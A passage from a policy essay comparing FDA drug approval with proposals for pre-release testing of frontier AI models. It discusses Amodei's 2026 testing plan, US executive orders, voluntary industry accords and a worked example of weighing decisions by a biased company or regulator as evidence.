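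Her claim that American leadership in biotechnology exists "precisely because" of the FDA goes too far, since the country also has rich investors, strong universities and high drug prices. She herself reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell by a factor of about 80 between 1950 and 2010. Like the critics, she also worries that regulation prices out small companies. Her point about competition still holds, and it applies even to a company that would like to be careful.

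### Amodei's proposal and the law in December 2026

Dario Amodei's plan of June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, falls between these positions. It would require outside testing of every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. A public agency or private testers licensed by the government could run the tests. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Amodei patterned the plan on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

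This answers some of the critics. Developers wouldn't have to prove that a model is useful, a requirement that added so much time to drug approval after 1962, and small models would be exempt. In the same essay, Amodei asks the FDA to approve drugs faster because he fears that AI will produce more good candidates than the agency can handle. But the plan's main check still comes at release. Security standards and prompt reporting of incidents would help with harm during development, but they wouldn't let a regulator prevent that harm. The computing threshold could also miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

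Anthropic, Amodei's company, would be among those regulated, and Axios expected opponents to say that it wants strict rules to protect its own position. OpenAI has also called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Both companies may want to keep out smaller rivals, or may be willing to slow down only if everyone else does, and we can't tell which from the proposals alone.

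Federal law does not require AI models to be approved before release. Trump's June order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, and it rules out mandatory licensing (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government completed the details in August but had not published them by September. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, which Amodei describes as transparency laws. Senators have discussed creating a duty to prevent catastrophic risks and letting the federal government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in court. No text was public as of September, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington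 block unsafe models*.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on 29 September. Trump said they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Londono, at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed this kind of self-regulation but said it leaves questions open (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

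The United States therefore has voluntary tests that don't lead to a formal decision, and it can restrict models through export controls without relying on any published test. Carpenter and Ezell's definition requires the tests and the restrictions to be linked. Without that link, companies don't know what they must prove, and outsiders can't tell whether a blocked model was dangerous.

### How to correct for a lean

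One way to correct for a lean is to treat each decision as a piece of evidence. Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous. An eager company releases 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the dangerous ones. A cautious regulator approves 70% of the safe ones and 5% of the dangerous ones. The chance that a particular model is dangerous then depends on who made the decision:

| Decision-maker | If the model goes ahead | If it is held back |
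|---|---|---|
| Eager company | 7% | 47% |
| Cautious regulator | 0.8% | 26% |

The company's decision to release a model barely lowers the original 10%, but its decision to hold one back is strong evidence of danger because it goes against the company's interest. The regulator's approval is very reassuring, while its refusal is weaker evidence of danger than the company's decision to hold back. These percentages are invented, and the pattern can change. A company afraid of lawsuits may act like the cautious regulator about medical advice, and a drug reviewer facing a deadline and angry patients may act more like the eager company. If a government blocks a company it is already fighting, the decision is weak evidence about the model until officials publish their reasons.

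Someone who has already estimated the deaths from a delay and the risk it removes shouldn't then adjust for regulators' timidity or companies' greed. Those biases affect how far to trust a regulator's or company's decisions and figures, but not how many people would die from a late cure or an unsafe model.
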